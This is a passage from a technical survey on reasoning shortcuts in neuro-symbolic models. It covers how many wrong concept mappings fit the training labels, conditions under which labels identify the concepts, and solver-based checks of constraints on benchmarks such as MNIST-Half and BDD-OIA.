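To fix this, Li and colleagues rewrite the rule in the equivalent form "not P, or Q" and give each half a weight. Training adjusts these weights along with the network, so different images can satisfy the rule in different ways. For the sixes, the weights gradually shifted to the intended half. The network reached 98.8 per cent accuracy, comparable to training with all the labels.

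Whether trivial satisfaction is also a reasoning shortcut depends on the rule and on the design of the predictor. For example, a weaker driving rule requires the car to stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, but does not determine what the car does otherwise. An extractor that reports "neither" for every frame never breaks this rule.

- With the Semantic Loss, the penalty for this extractor is −log 1 = 0 on every frame. The network has a separate output for the action, which it can learn directly from the labels. All losses can reach their minimum although the concepts are useless, so trivial satisfaction has the same effect as a reasoning shortcut.
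- DeepProbLog divides the probability evenly between the two actions when the concepts leave both open. A frame with the label "stop" then gets a probability of 0.5, whereas reporting a red light would give it 1. Always reporting "neither" is not optimal.

Under the original "if and only if" rule, predicting neither a pedestrian nor a red light implies "go" and contradicts every "stop" label, so this solution fails in both designs. The swap remains optimal in both, and it is not trivial, because the swapped model regularly predicts pedestrians and red lights, but in the wrong places. A remedy for trivial satisfaction therefore does not necessarily help against reasoning shortcuts. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues object that the method of Li and colleagues spreads probability over all concepts that satisfy the rules, including unintended ones.

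### The same name in question answering

Language model researchers use the term "reasoning shortcut" for a different problem. Multi-hop questions require a model to combine several facts. In the survey's example, the question is which city in the Orange Free State was the birthplace of the man who wrote *The Lord of the Rings*. A model should first identify J. R. R. Tolkien and then find his birthplace, Bloemfontein. Jiang and Bansal (2019) found that models trained on some datasets of this kind often match keywords instead. If the text mentions only one city in the Orange Free State, the model can give the right answer without knowing who wrote the book.

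This is closer to the spurious features that Geirhos and colleagues describe. Where the keyword clue works, the model answers correctly on both training questions and new questions of the same type. More such questions would contain the same clue, but a text that names a second city in the Orange Free State would expose the problem. The model skips a reasoning step, whereas a neuro-symbolic predictor with a reasoning shortcut carries out every step correctly but starts from the wrong concepts. Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues suggest a possible link between the two failures through models that learn their own rules, but nobody has worked it out.

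### When training lacks some combinations

More data of the same kind cannot remove a reasoning shortcut, but data with new combinations sometimes can. In the earlier example with two sums, 2 + 3 = 5 and 4 + 5 = 9, Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues show that two more examples are enough to remove every shortcut. The first, 5 + 5 = 10, determines the value of the 5, and 4 + 5 = 9 then determines the 4. The second, 3 + 5 = 8, determines the 3, and 2 + 3 = 5 then determines the 2.

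A reasoning shortcut can look like an ordinary failure to generalise. *Differentiable Logic Programming* uses a task called MNIST-Half, which has only the digits 0 to 4 and four sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. The first two sums force the network to read 0 and 1 correctly. The other two allow it to read 2, 3 and 4 correctly, as 3, 2 and 3, or as 4, 1 and 2. A network that reads them as 3, 2 and 3 gets all four sums right but answers 5 for 3 + 4, because it reads the digits as 2 and 3. Someone who saw only this mistake might conclude that the network had learned the digits but could not handle a new pair.

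The driving task shows how to tell the two apart. Suppose that in the training data pedestrians cross only when the cars have a red light, so that a pedestrian without a red light never appears. Four different extractors fit all the training labels:

| Extractor | Concepts in the scenes seen in training | Reading of a pedestrian without a red light | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps the two concepts | wrong for a red light alone | red light only | stop |
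| Never reports a pedestrian | wrong when both are present | neither | go |
| Misses the pedestrian only in the new scene | right | neither | go |
| Mistakes the new scene for a red light | right | red light only | stop |

The extractor that never reports a pedestrian and the one that misses the pedestrian only in the new scene lead to the same action in all four scenes, so no test of the labels can separate them. Annotating the concepts in fresh frames of the training scenes can. A shortcut predictor gets the concepts wrong in those frames, while a model that has failed to generalise gets them right there and wrong only in the new scene. Under the survey's definition, all four remappings are reasoning shortcuts because none of them is the identity. Guarantees from statistical learning theory limit the concept error only on data like the training data, so they cover errors in familiar scenes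 but not in the new one.

Labelled frames of the new scene can also be used to test whether more varied data would fix the model. They reveal the errors of both extractors that lead to "go", and training on them would remove those errors. Training would not change the other two extractors, because they already lead to "stop". The one that mistakes the new scene for a red light would become a shortcut predictor once the scene is part of the training data, even though its weights would stay the same.

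## How many wrong concept mappings fit the labels

The four faulty extractors for streets without lone pedestrians are only a sample. Concepts take finitely many values, so for a small task we can list every deterministic concept remapping, check each against the labels, and count the shortcuts exactly. From the count, we can also see which features of a task produce shortcuts.

### The counting formula

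Marconato, Vergari and colleagues proved the central result in 2023. In the notation of the 2026 survey, the number of deterministic shortcuts is

Σ_(learnable α) 1{β*(α(g)) = β*(g) for every g in the support} − 1.

The sum runs over all deterministic remappings that the network can learn. The term 1{…} is 1 if replacing each true combination g with the reported combination α(g) never changes the label, and 0 otherwise. The −1 excludes the identity, which always meets this condition but is not a shortcut.

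The theorem assumes, as before, that each input has exactly one combination of concept values and each combination has exactly one label. It counts remappings instead of networks because deterministic remappings and networks correspond one to one on the training data. α(g) is the extractor's average output over all images that show g. If the remapping is deterministic, this average gives one combination a probability of 1, so the extractor must give that combination a probability of 1 for practically every image of g.

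The 2023 theorem counts all deterministic optima, including the correct one, so its result is always at least 1. The survey subtracts the correct mapping (the identity) but still puts the threshold for shortcuts at a count "greater than 1", which is a mistake because a single wrong mapping is already a shortcut. In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) derive the same formula as a special case of a count for models that also learn their rules, and correctly set the threshold at any count above zero.

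Take the small driving task without the green light. Suppose the data contain all four scenes and the network can learn any map.

| True scene | Action | Reports that keep the action | Options |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | go | neither | 1 |
| red light only | stop | red light only, pedestrian only, both | 3 |
| pedestrian only | stop | red light only, pedestrian only, both | 3 |
| both | stop | red light only, pedestrian only, both | 3 |

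The network's output for one scene does not limit its output for another, so the numbers of options multiply. One scene has only one output that gives the right action, and the other three have three each. Of the 4⁴ = 256 possible maps, 1 · 3³ = 27 therefore give the right action in every scene. One of these is the identity, and the other 26 are shortcuts.

Most of these 26 shortcuts are worse than the swap of pedestrians and red lights. In 21 of them, at least two of the three stop scenes get the same report, so the concepts collapse. The other five rearrange the stop scenes without merging any. The swap is one of these five, and it is the only shortcut that renaming the concepts could repair. The other four mix up whole scenes, for example by reporting "both" for a red light alone.

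The count depends on four things, which Marconato, Vergari and colleagues identify as the causes of reasoning shortcuts. The rules determine β*, the training data determine the support, the training objective determines the condition a map must meet, and the network's architecture determines which maps are in the sum.

### Rules that give many combinations the same label

Suppose M combinations of concept values share a label and the network can learn any map. The network can report each of the M combinations as any of the M without changing the label, which gives Mᴹ possibilities. If the data contain every combination, the number of maps that fit the labels is the product of these factors over all labels. A label with one combination contributes a factor of 1, a label with two contributes 4, a label with three contributes 27, and a label with ten contributes ten billion.

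Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues compare two rules for the same two binary concepts. Under Y = 2C₁ + C₂, the four combinations have different labels (0, 1, 2 and 3), so the identity is the only valid map. Under Y = C₁ ∨ C₂, three combinations share the positive label. This is the rule for stopping at pedestrians or red lights, which has 26 shortcuts.

Concepts that the rule ignores also increase the count. Adding the green light back to the driving task gives eight combinations. Two lead to "go" and six to "stop", so the number of valid maps rises from 27 to 2² · 6⁶ = 186,624.

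The number of valid maps is very large for realistic tasks. In digit addition with all 100 pairs, ten pairs have the sum 9, and this label alone contributes a factor of 10¹⁰. The full product is about 5 × 10⁷⁸. In BDD-OIA, a left turn depends on six binary concepts, three reasons for turning and three obstacles. The turn is possible if there is at least one reason and no obstacle, which is true of 7 combinations and false of 57. That gives 7⁷ · 57⁵⁷ valid maps, or about 10¹⁰⁶. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues calculated such products for three groups of actions (forward movement and stopping, left turns, and right turns) and multiplied them to get a number with 904 digits.

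These counts show whether wrong concepts can fit the labels, but not how often a trained network will learn them. In the 2023 experiment on exhaustive digit addition, some of the DeepProbLog and Semantic Loss models learned no shortcut, even though wrong maps vastly outnumbered the correct one. Gradient training therefore clearly does not pick a map at random from those that fit the labels.

### Which maps the network can learn

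The exclusive or (XOR) of two bits shows how much the architecture matters. The input is two images, each of a 0 or a 1, and the label is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are equal. Each label fits two of the four bit combinations, so an unrestricted network has 2² · 2² = 16 valid maps out of 256, and 15 of them are shortcuts. One shortcut collapses the four combinations into two by mapping equal bits to (0, 0) and different bits to (0, 1).

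Now suppose one network reads each image separately. How it maps 0 and 1 determines the whole remapping, so only four remappings are possible.

| Reading of 0 | Reading of 1 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | all labels right |
| 1 | 0 | all labels right |
| 0 | 0 | different bits look equal |
| 1 | 1 | different bits look equal |

The network can still flip both bits, because this doesn't change whether they are equal. The count of wrong mappings is therefore 2 − 1 = 1, a case the survey's threshold would miss.

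The same calculation gives the following numbers of valid maps for other rules on two bits. These counts include the identity map and apply when the training data contain all four combinations of the bits.

| Rule for the label | Combinations per label | Unrestricted network | One network reading each bit separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2C₁ + C₂ | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C₁ + C₂ | 1, 2, 1 | 4 | 1 |
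| C₁ XOR C₂ | 2, 2 | 16 | 2 |
| C₁ or C₂ | 1, 3 | 27 | 1 |
| always the same label | 4 | 256 | 4 |

For an unrestricted network, "or" allows more shortcuts than XOR, because Mᴹ grows so fast that an uneven split of the combinations outweighs an even one. XOR allows more when the network reads each bit separately. Under "or", two zeros have the label 0, which forces the network to read 0 as 0, and a 0 with a 1 has the label 1, which forces it to read 1 as 1. XOR doesn't change when both bits flip, so no example rules out reading every bit flipped. The number of combinations per label therefore poorly predicts how many shortcuts remain once the architecture limits the maps.

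When the label is the parity of three bits, each label has four combinations, so an unrestricted network has 4⁴ · 4⁴ = 65,536 valid maps. A single network that reads the bits one at a time has only one valid map, the identity, because flipping all three bits changes the parity. This explains why processing the bits separately removed every shortcut in the 2023 parity experiment. If each bit had its own network instead, three shortcuts would remain, because flipping any two bits preserves the parity.

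Reading each digit separately doesn't help if the label contains too little information. Bortolotti and colleagues use a task whose label is only whether the sum of two digits is odd or even. A network that reads each digit separately can read each even digit as any even digit and each odd digit as any odd digit, and still get every label right. It can also read every even digit as an odd one and every odd digit as an even one. This gives 2 · 5⁵ · 5⁵ = 19,531,250 mappings that fit the labels. If the label is the sum itself, only the correct mapping fits, because two images of the same digit d have the label 2d, so the network has to read each of them as d.

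In the driving task, the pedestrian and the traffic light are in the same image. If the output for red lights could depend only on red lights, and the output for pedestrians only on pedestrians, all 26 shortcuts would disappear. But a network that processes the whole image has no such restriction, and separating the pedestrian from the traffic light is harder than separating a pair of digits.

When the architecture restricts the maps, a simple product formula no longer gives the number of valid ones. Counting them by hand is practical only for small tasks, and larger ones require software.

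### Which combinations the training data contain

Return to the training set with only two sums, 2 + 3 = 5 and 4 + 5 = 9, and a network that reads each digit separately. The readings of 2 and 3 can be any two digits that add up to 5, and there are six such pairs in order, from (0, 5) to (5, 0). The readings of 4 and 5 have to add up to 9, which gives ten pairs. Together there are 6 · 10 = 60 valid readings of these four digits, of which 59 are wrong. (The other six digits do not occur in the data, so nothing restricts how the network would read them.)

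The problem is milder here than in the driving task because only 24 of the 59 wrong mappings merge two digits. Renaming the concepts could repair the other 35.

| Training sums | Valid readings of 2, 3, 4 and 5 |
|---|---|
| 2 + 3 = 5 and 4 + 5 = 9 | 60 |
| the same, and 5 + 5 = 10 | 6 |
| the same, and 3 + 5 = 8 | 1 |

As before, 5 + 5 = 10 determines the readings of 4 and 5, and 3 + 5 = 8 determines those of 2 and 3. Adding only 3 + 5 = 8 would also have reduced the 60 readings to six. Adding 3 + 2 = 5 would have removed none, because it gives the same equation as 2 + 3 = 5.

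The earlier example with even digits works the same way. Its four sums are 0 + 6 = 6, 2 + 8 = 10, 4 + 6 = 10 and 4 + 8 = 12. These are four equations in five digits, so one reading is free. If the network reads 6 as t, it must read 0 as 6 − t, 2 as 8 − t, 4 as 10 − t and 8 as t + 2. These are all digits between 0 and 9 only if t is between 1 and 6. The correct reading is t = 6, and t = 1 gives the shortcut that reads every even digit as an odd one. The dataset in the 2023 experiments also has four sums of odd digits with the same structure, so there are 6 · 6 = 36 valid readings. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues give the number as 7 · 7, but each set of four equations has only six solutions.

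New sums are so effective here because the network reads a digit the same way wherever it occurs. A network that processes both images together can read the 5 in (5, 5) differently from the 5 in (4, 5). Adding 5 + 5 = 10 then limits only the reading of (5, 5), to the nine pairs that add up to 10, and the two original pairs still have 60 possible combinations of readings. Even data that covers every pair of digits can therefore leave an enormous number of shortcuts for this network, while a network that looks at one digit at a time has only one valid reading.

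Combinations missing from the data increase the count, because the survey's definition treats a map as a shortcut if it gets any scene wrong, even one that never occurs in the data. If the driving data never show a pedestrian without a red light, an unrestricted network can report any of four scenes for that combination. The number of valid maps becomes 1 · 3 · 3 · 4 = 36, and the number of shortcuts rises from 26 to 35. In 32 of these, the model gets the concepts wrong in at least one training scene. In the other three, it is wrong only about the missing combination.

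### What the training objective requires

The condition β*(α(g)) = β*(g) in the formula comes from maximising the label likelihood. Different designs of neuro-symbolic predictor share the same deterministic shortcuts, so switching between them does not lower the count.

Adding a training goal can reduce the number of wrong mappings that fit the labels. Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues consider the collapsed mapping for the two-sum data, which maps images of both 2 and 5 to the concept 4. If the model also had to reconstruct the images from its concepts, the concept 4 would have to produce a 2 in some cases and a 5 in others, so this mapping would no longer reach the lowest possible loss.

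In the idealised case, perfect reconstruction requires the network to report a different combination for each true one. A label with M combinations then contributes a factor of M · (M − 1) · … · 1 to an unrestricted network's count of maps, instead of Mᴹ. The count falls from 27 to 6 for the driving task and from 65,536 to 576 for the parity of three bits. For the two sums, 36 of the 60 readings remain. The swap of pedestrians and red lights remains valid because it keeps the scenes distinct.

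### Mixtures of deterministic maps

So far, the network has been certain of its concepts. A remapping that spreads its probability over several reports can be written as a weighted average of deterministic maps,

α(g) = Σ_a λ_a a(g),

where the weights λ_a are not negative and add up to 1. Mathematicians call this a convex combination. As noted earlier, averages of valid deterministic maps are the only optima of a probabilistic predictor when every combination has exactly one label.

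Such averages are optimal because of how a probabilistic inference layer adds up probabilities. If two maps both give the correct label a probability of 1, a weighted average of them gives it λ · 1 + (1 − λ) · 1 = 1.

There are no other optima, because any optimal remapping is an average of deterministic maps that get all the labels right. The correct label can have a probability of 1 only if every combination with positive probability leads to it. Choosing one such combination for each true combination therefore always gives such a map. If we choose at random, with the probabilities that the model assigns, the average of the resulting maps is the original remapping.

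For example, the earlier mixture splits its probability evenly between "pedestrian only" and "red light only" in all three stop scenes. Choosing one of the two outputs for each scene gives 2³ = 8 deterministic maps, and the mixture is their average, with a weight of 1/8 on each. All eight are shortcuts, since none of them outputs "both" when both are present. The weights are not unique, because the mixture is also the average of just two of these maps, one that outputs "pedestrian only" in all three scenes and one that outputs "red light only" in all three.

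A single deterministic shortcut creates infinitely many mixtures, because it can be averaged with the identity mapping in any proportion. Some predictors cannot express all of these mixtures. DeepProbLog assumes that concepts are independent given the image, so it cannot split probability evenly between "red light only" and "pedestrian only" on a single image. It can split probability evenly between "red light only" and "both" by giving the red light a probability of 1 and the pedestrian a probability of 0.5.

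In Logic Tensor Networks, an average of two optimal maps can fail to be optimal for a different reason, which is how their fuzzy logic computes "or". By default, the truth value of "A or B" is a + b − ab, where a and b are the truth values of A and B. If a pedestrian has truth value λ and a red light has 1 − λ, the result is 1 − λ + λ². This is 0.75 for λ = 0.5 and reaches 1 only when λ is 0 or 1.

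The result for probabilistic predictors also depends on each concept combination having exactly one label. Suppose the cars in some scene stop 75 per cent of the time, and the rules require a stop for one concept combination but allow either action for another. DeepProbLog then gives "stop" a probability of 1 for the first combination and 0.5 for the second. An equal mixture of the two matches the 75 per cent exactly, so the mixture is optimal even though neither combination is optimal alone.

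### When a count of zero rules out every shortcut

The formula counts only deterministic shortcuts. A count of zero excludes mixtures as well if the inference layer meets a condition that Bortolotti and colleagues call extremality. Roughly, a model must not be able to reach full certainty about the label while dividing its probability between concept combinations that have different labels. In the survey's version, for any two combinations c and c′ with different most probable labels, and any λ strictly between 0 and 1,

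max_y β(λc + (1 − λ)c′)_y < max(max_y β(c)_y, max_y β(c′)_y).

Here λc + (1 − λ)c′ is the distribution that puts probability λ on c and 1 − λ on c′, and β(…)_y is the resulting probability of label y.

In digit addition, for example, the pair (0, 1) has the label 1 and the pair (0, 2) has the label 2. If a probabilistic predictor assigns the pairs probabilities λ and 1 − λ, the labels get the same probabilities. The larger is below 1, whereas either pair alone gives its label a probability of 1. The inequality must be strict. No probability exceeds 1, so with "at most" in place of "less than", every layer that follows deterministic rules would satisfy it.

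An inference layer that applies the rules only to the most probable combination of concepts would violate extremality. With probability 0.6 on (0, 1) and 0.4 on (0, 2), it would give the label 1 a probability of 1. A model could then keep spreading probability over several concept combinations and still have the highest possible likelihood, even in a task with no deterministic shortcuts. According to Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, extremality holds for probabilistic predictors, for the Semantic Loss, and for Logic Tensor Networks that use the standard families of fuzzy "and" and "or".

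Bortolotti and colleagues proved the theorem for models that also learn their rules, and the survey restates it for fixed rules. If the layer satisfies extremality, the usual assumptions about the data hold, and the count is zero, then every predictor that maximizes the likelihood has the identity as its remapping, and its extractor equals the true one on the data. This follows from the argument about picks. Extremality ensures that every combination with positive probability leads to the right label, so any set of picks is a valid deterministic map. If the identity is the only such map, all the probability must be on the true concepts. The training objective then has only the intended optimum, a property called identifiability.

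The theorem applies to models at the maximum likelihood, but it does not guarantee that training will reach that maximum. Its main requirement is also hard to meet, because for an unrestricted network the count is zero only if the data contain every combination and no two combinations share a label. Digit addition has 100 combinations but only 19 labels, and the small driving task has four scenes but only two actions. In such tasks, labels can determine the concepts only if something else, such as reading each digit separately, limits the maps that the network can learn or that the objective accepts.

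## When labels do determine the concepts

In digit addition, the same labels can determine the concepts for one network but not for another. Several researchers have looked for general conditions under which a network that predicts the labels correctly must also have learned the correct concepts. They make different assumptions about the data, the network and the rules, so their theorems can lead to different conclusions about the same task.

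### How much a label excludes

*Analysis for Abductive Learning and Neural-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Yang, Wei and colleagues, 2024) measures how far the labels narrow down the concepts. It defines the knowledge complexity, D, as the average number of concept combinations that contradict an example's label. If there are |C| combinations, D is at most |C| − 1, because the true combination never contradicts the label. D reaches this maximum only if every label in the data fits exactly one combination.

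In the small driving task without the green light, "go" contradicts three of the four scenes and "stop" contradicts one. If all four scenes are equally common, D = ¼ · 3 + ¾ · 1 = 1.5, out of a possible 3. The measure depends on the data as well as the rules. A dataset that contains only 0 + 0 = 0 has a complexity of 99, the maximum for digit pairs. One that contains only 0 + 1 = 1 has a complexity of 98, because the pair (1, 0) also sums to 1.

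Their second measure, the shortcut risk, is a difference between two losses:

shortcut risk = concept loss − label loss.

The concept loss is the average of −log p(true concepts | x) over the whole data distribution, and the label loss is the average of −log p(y | x; K) over the training set. Yang and colleagues proved that if the network can learn any map and D is below |C| − 1, the shortcut risk has no upper limit. Suppose a label fits two combinations of concepts, and the extractor gives the true one probability δ and the wrong one 1 − δ. Both lead to the right label, so the label loss is zero, but the concept loss contains −log δ, which grows without limit as δ approaches zero. The risk can therefore be infinite even when most concepts are right, if the extractor is certain of a wrong combination on a small share of the images.

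The risk becomes finite if something restricts the network. The theorem assumes, among other things, that pre-training has pushed the probability of every wrong combination below some small ε. The expected shortcut risk is then at most ½ ln(|C| − D) plus a constant that depends on ε. For digit addition with all pairs equally common, 6.7 pairs fit the label on average, so the first term is ½ ln 6.7, or about 0.95. But with ε = 0.001, the 99 wrong pairs have a total probability of at most 0.099, so the true pair has at least 0.901 and the concept loss is at most 0.104. In this example, the assumption alone gives a much better guarantee than the theorem.

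Yang and colleagues also found in experiments that shortcut risk falls as the knowledge becomes more complex. Neither measure is a reliable guide to a particular model, though. *A Learnability Analysis on Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, by He and Li, points out that a low shortcut risk does not guarantee a low concept error. Under the rule Y = 2C₁ + C₂, for example, each label fits only one combination, so the two losses are equal on the same data, and even an untrained network that gives every combination a probability of 0.25 has a shortcut risk of zero.

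Knowledge complexity also doesn't account for the architecture. A single network that reads each bit separately can still satisfy XOR by flipping both bits, but it has no shortcut for "or", so "or" is safer. Knowledge complexity suggests the reverse, because XOR has a complexity of 2 and "or" has 1.5 when all four combinations of two bits are equally common.

According to a further theorem, Abductive Learning, which trains on one selected combination instead of all admissible ones, has a consistently smaller shortcut risk. For any given network this follows from the definition, because the shortcut risk is calculated by subtracting the training loss, and the loss on the selected combination is at least as large as the ordinary label loss. The concepts need not be any better. Yang and colleagues get a more useful bound by assuming that the selection step usually picks the true combination,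 but a step that accurate would provide much of the information that concept annotations would.

### One network for every part of the input

Wang, Tsamoura and Roth (2023), in *On Learning Latent Models with Multi-Instance Weak Supervision*, centred their analysis on the shared network, a single classifier that reads each of the input's k parts, such as k digit images. The parts are independent draws from the same distribution, and a known rule σ turns their k true values into the label.

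Their condition concerns only inputs whose parts all have the same value. The rule is k-unambiguous (M-unambiguous in the paper, which writes M for the number of parts) if

σ(a, …, a) ≠ σ(b, …, b) for any two different values a and b.

The sum of two bits passes, because 0 + 0 = 0 and 1 + 1 = 2. The parity of three bits also passes, because 0 + 0 + 0 is even and 1 + 1 + 1 is odd. XOR fails, because 0 XOR 0 and 1 XOR 1 are both 0. The parity of the sum of two digits also fails, because two equal digits always have an even sum.

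The condition is necessary because Wang and colleagues want a guarantee for every possible distribution, including one that always produces the same image. If that image shows a 0 and the classifier reads it as a 1, the predicted XOR is still correct every time, so the label error is 0 even though the concept error is 100 per cent.

It is also sufficient, and a short calculation shows why. Let p_ab be the probability that an image shows a and the classifier reads b, with b different from a. Since the parts are independent, all k of them show a and get the reading b with probability p_ab^k. The label is then wrong, because the rule is k-unambiguous. Adding up these cases shows that the label error is at least the sum of all p_ab^k, while the concept error is the sum of all p_ab. With n possible values there are fewer than n² such pairs, and the inequality between means gives

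concept error ≤ (n^(2k−2) · label error)^(1/k).

For two digits, the concept error is at most ten times the square root of the label error, so a model that gets 0.01 per cent of the sums wrong has a concept error of at most 10 per cent. This guarantee is weak for imperfect models, but it rules out every shortcut when the label error is zero.

Wang and colleagues then calculated how many training examples are enough. Suppose some classifier in the family gets every label right. With probability at least 1 − δ, any classifier that fits all m training labels has a concept error below ε if

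m ≥ C₀ · (n^(2k−2)/ε^k) · [d log(6nkd) · log(n^(2k−2)/ε^k) + log(1/δ)].

Here C₀ is a constant, and d is the Natarajan dimension, which measures how flexible the family of classifiers is. For two digits and a concept error of 1 per cent, the factor n^(2k−2)/ε^k is a million. It falls to 1/ε = 100 if the rule is also 1-unambiguous, meaning that for at least one position, changing the value there always changes the label. Sums have this property, but products do not, since 0 · 1 and 0 · 2 are both 0. These are worst-case numbers, and practical results are better. On weighted sums with known weights, the digit classifiers exceeded 98 per cent accuracy even with ten digits per example.

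Addition passes the test, yet the training set with only 2 + 3 = 5 and 4 + 5 = 9 leaves 59 wrong readings. This is possible because the training set violates the sampling assumption. If 2, 3, 4 and 5 are equally common and the two images are independent, one pair in 16 is (2, 2). Its label is 4, which forces the network to read a 2 as a 2. The probability that 100 independent pairs include no (2, 2) is about 0.2 per cent. In the training set with only two sums, a 2 always comes with a 3, so (2, 2) never appears, no matter how large the dataset is.

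The condition is stricter for parts that need different classifiers. Suppose the left image always shows a 1 and the right image always shows a 7, and two separate networks classify them as 7 and 1. The sum is always right even though both networks are always wrong. Wang and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that no network has an error rate near 100 per cent. They also require the label to change whenever one network's value changes. The driving rule fails this requirement because the label remains "stop" when the pedestrian is removed from a scene with a red light.

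But the previous count showed that two separate detectors, one responding only to pedestrians and one only to red lights, have no shortcuts if the data contain all four scenes. The requirement is stricter because it has to work for every distribution, including one containing only the scene with both a pedestrian and a red light. *Neuro-symbolic Weak Supervision* (2025) similarly notes that a rule failing the condition has no worst-case guarantee, though a particular training run may still learn the right concepts.

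### Solving the training set as a puzzle

He and Li object that inputs with identical parts often make no sense in practice. For example, a rule about a traffic light and a pedestrian can't be meaningfully applied to two traffic lights. In their 2025 analysis, they replace the requirement for such inputs with a check of the training data.

He and Li assume that the network already groups images correctly. It gives two images the same reading exactly when they show the same concept, although it may have the wrong name for the group. Pre-training on unlabelled images can bring a network close to this. Learning then only has to name each group, which He and Li call the derived constraint satisfaction problem. The groups are the unknowns, the names are the values they may take, and the training examples are the conditions those values must meet.

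The two-sum data give the conditions V₂ + V₃ = 5 and V₄ + V₅ = 9, where V₂ is the digit the model assigns to images of a 2. By their theorem, a task is learnable exactly when its derived problem has one solution. These two equations have many solutions, but adding the sums 5 + 5 = 10 and 3 + 5 = 8 to the data leaves only one.

For a task with one solution, enough examples are

N > (1/κ) · ln(|B|/ε),

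where |B| is the number of concept combinations that can occur and κ is the probability of the rarest one. The proof is simple. A given combination is missing after N examples with probability at most (1 − κ)^N, which is at most e^(−κN). The probability that any of them is missing is at most |B| times as large. For 100 equally common digit pairs and ε = 0.01, this gives 100 · ln 10,000, or about 921 examples. That is far fewer than the bound of Wang and colleagues requires, because the calculation leaves out the work of learning to group the images.

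If the network keeps different concepts apart, different groups must have different names, but He and Li's definition of the derived problem omits this condition. The omission matters for MNIST-Half, the task with the digits 0 to 4 and four sums. Its equations have three solutions, and the two wrong ones each give two digits the same name. Without the condition, the task would count as unlearnable under the theorem, even though no network that satisfies the grouping assumption could learn either wrong solution.

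He and Li's reported results fit the version that requires different digits to have different names. One experiment gives two labels for each digit pair, the remainders of the sum after division by 2 and by 3. Together these determine the sum up to multiples of 6. Under this condition, a network can only exchange 0 with 6, 1 with 7, 2 with 8 and 3 with 9, which leaves eight digits uncertain, the number He and Li report. If two digits could share a name, the network could also shift every digit by three, and all ten would be uncertain.

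This number, the disagreement d, counts the concepts whose names differ between solutions. If there are L equally common concepts, a solution picked at random has an average error of at most d/L. Disagreement predicts the error better than the number of solutions does. For example, suppose the label is the remainder of a digit sum after division by 9 in one task and by 10 in another. Each task has one wrong solution that keeps all digits distinct. For 9, the solution swaps 0 and 9 and leaves the other eight digits correct. For 10, it shifts every digit by five, so 0 becomes 5, 7 becomes 2, and all ten digits are wrong.

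Tasks that are unlearnable alone can become learnable when combined. The remainder of the digits' sum after division by 3 or by 4 alone leaves all ten digits uncertain, but the two remainders together determine the sum's remainder after division by 12. The only other possible assignment would shift every digit by six, which would turn a 4 into a 10, and 10 is not a digit. Experiments on MNIST were consistent with this, since the combination of 3 and 4 was learnable and the combination of 2 and 3 was not.

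### Checking the rules with a solver

Takemura and colleagues also treat shortcuts as solutions of a constraint satisfaction problem, but work from the rules and don't model how the data arise. They aim to check, before training, whether a set of constraints allows only the intended naming of the network's outputs.

In their four-digit example, where two pairs of outputs must each add to 3, they count only bijections, mappings that use every digit exactly once. The outputs for 0 and 3 can be (0, 3), (1, 2), (2, 1) or (3, 0). The two remaining digits then go to the outputs for 1 and 2 in either order, so there are 4 · 2 = 8 valid bijections, seven of which are shortcuts. Fixing the output for 1 at its correct value leaves two valid bijections. (The paper's introduction gives four, but its worked example gives two.) Fixing the output for 0 as well leaves only the intended mapping.

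A quick test is to check for swaps like these. Constraints have the discrimination property if exchanging two concept values never turns one valid mapping into another. If only one bijection is valid, the constraints must have this property, because a successful exchange would produce a second valid bijection.

The property is not sufficient to rule out shortcuts. In one task with three outputs, the second output must be one more than the first, and the third one more than the second, where 0 follows 2. The valid mappings are (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1). Exchanging any two values breaks a constraint, so the property holds, but two shortcuts remain because all three values can rotate together.

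Checking which outputs share a constraint doesn't show whether shortcuts exist either. The constraints in this example link all three outputs, but shortcuts remain. In MNIST-Half, the constraints on 0 and 1 are separate from those on 2, 3 and 4, yet only one bijection is valid. Takemura and colleagues leave a general sufficient condition as an open problem.

Without such a condition, one has to search, and they proved that the search is hard in the worst case:

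- **Deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete.** A single wrong mapping proves that a task has shortcuts, and anyone can check it quickly. No comparably short proof is known for the claim that none exists. The proof converts any logical formula into a task in which the intended mapping is always valid and every other valid mapping corresponds to one way of making the formula true. The task is free of shortcuts exactly when the formula can never be true.
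- **Counting the shortcuts is #P-complete**, by the same construction, because the number of shortcuts equals the number of ways to make the formula true.
- **Finding the smallest repair is NP-hard.** A repair adds constraints from a given list, each of which fixes some outputs at their correct values. Choosing as few as possible is the classic problem of covering a set with as few subsets as possible.

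Typical cases can still be easy to verify. The verification algorithm uses answer set programming, a form of logic programming in which a solver lists all solutions to a set of rules. It first checks that the intended mapping satisfies the constraints, then excludes that mapping and runs the solver to search for another. If there is none, the task has no bijective shortcuts.

A greedy repair algorithm then takes any shortcut the solver finds, picks an output that the shortcut gets wrong, fixes that output at its correct value, and repeats. Takemura and colleagues tested both algorithms on eight tasks from rsbench, a benchmark suite for reasoning shortcuts. Besides arithmetic, the suite includes two driving tasks (BDD-OIA and SDD-OIA) and two about the properties of objects (CLE4EVR and Kandinsky). The repair runs allowed non-bijective mappings.

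| Task | Outputs | Shortcuts, any mapping | Shortcuts, bijections only | Constraints added by greedy repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| MNIST-Math | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| BDD-OIA | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | 21 |
| SDD-OIA | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | failed |
| CLE4EVR | 8 | at least 10,000 | 5,759 | failed |
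| Kandinsky | 8 | at least 10,000 | 3,455 | 8 |

Every check took less than 0.6 seconds, although the solver stopped after 10,000 mappings. The 35 shortcuts for MNIST-EvenOdd, the task with four sums of even digits and four of odd ones, match the earlier count of 6 · 6 = 36 valid readings, one of which is correct. The figures for the last four tasks are less certain because their constraints come from two to eight hand-made examples, and a full training set might exclude many more mappings. Kandinsky also has only eight of its original 18 concepts.

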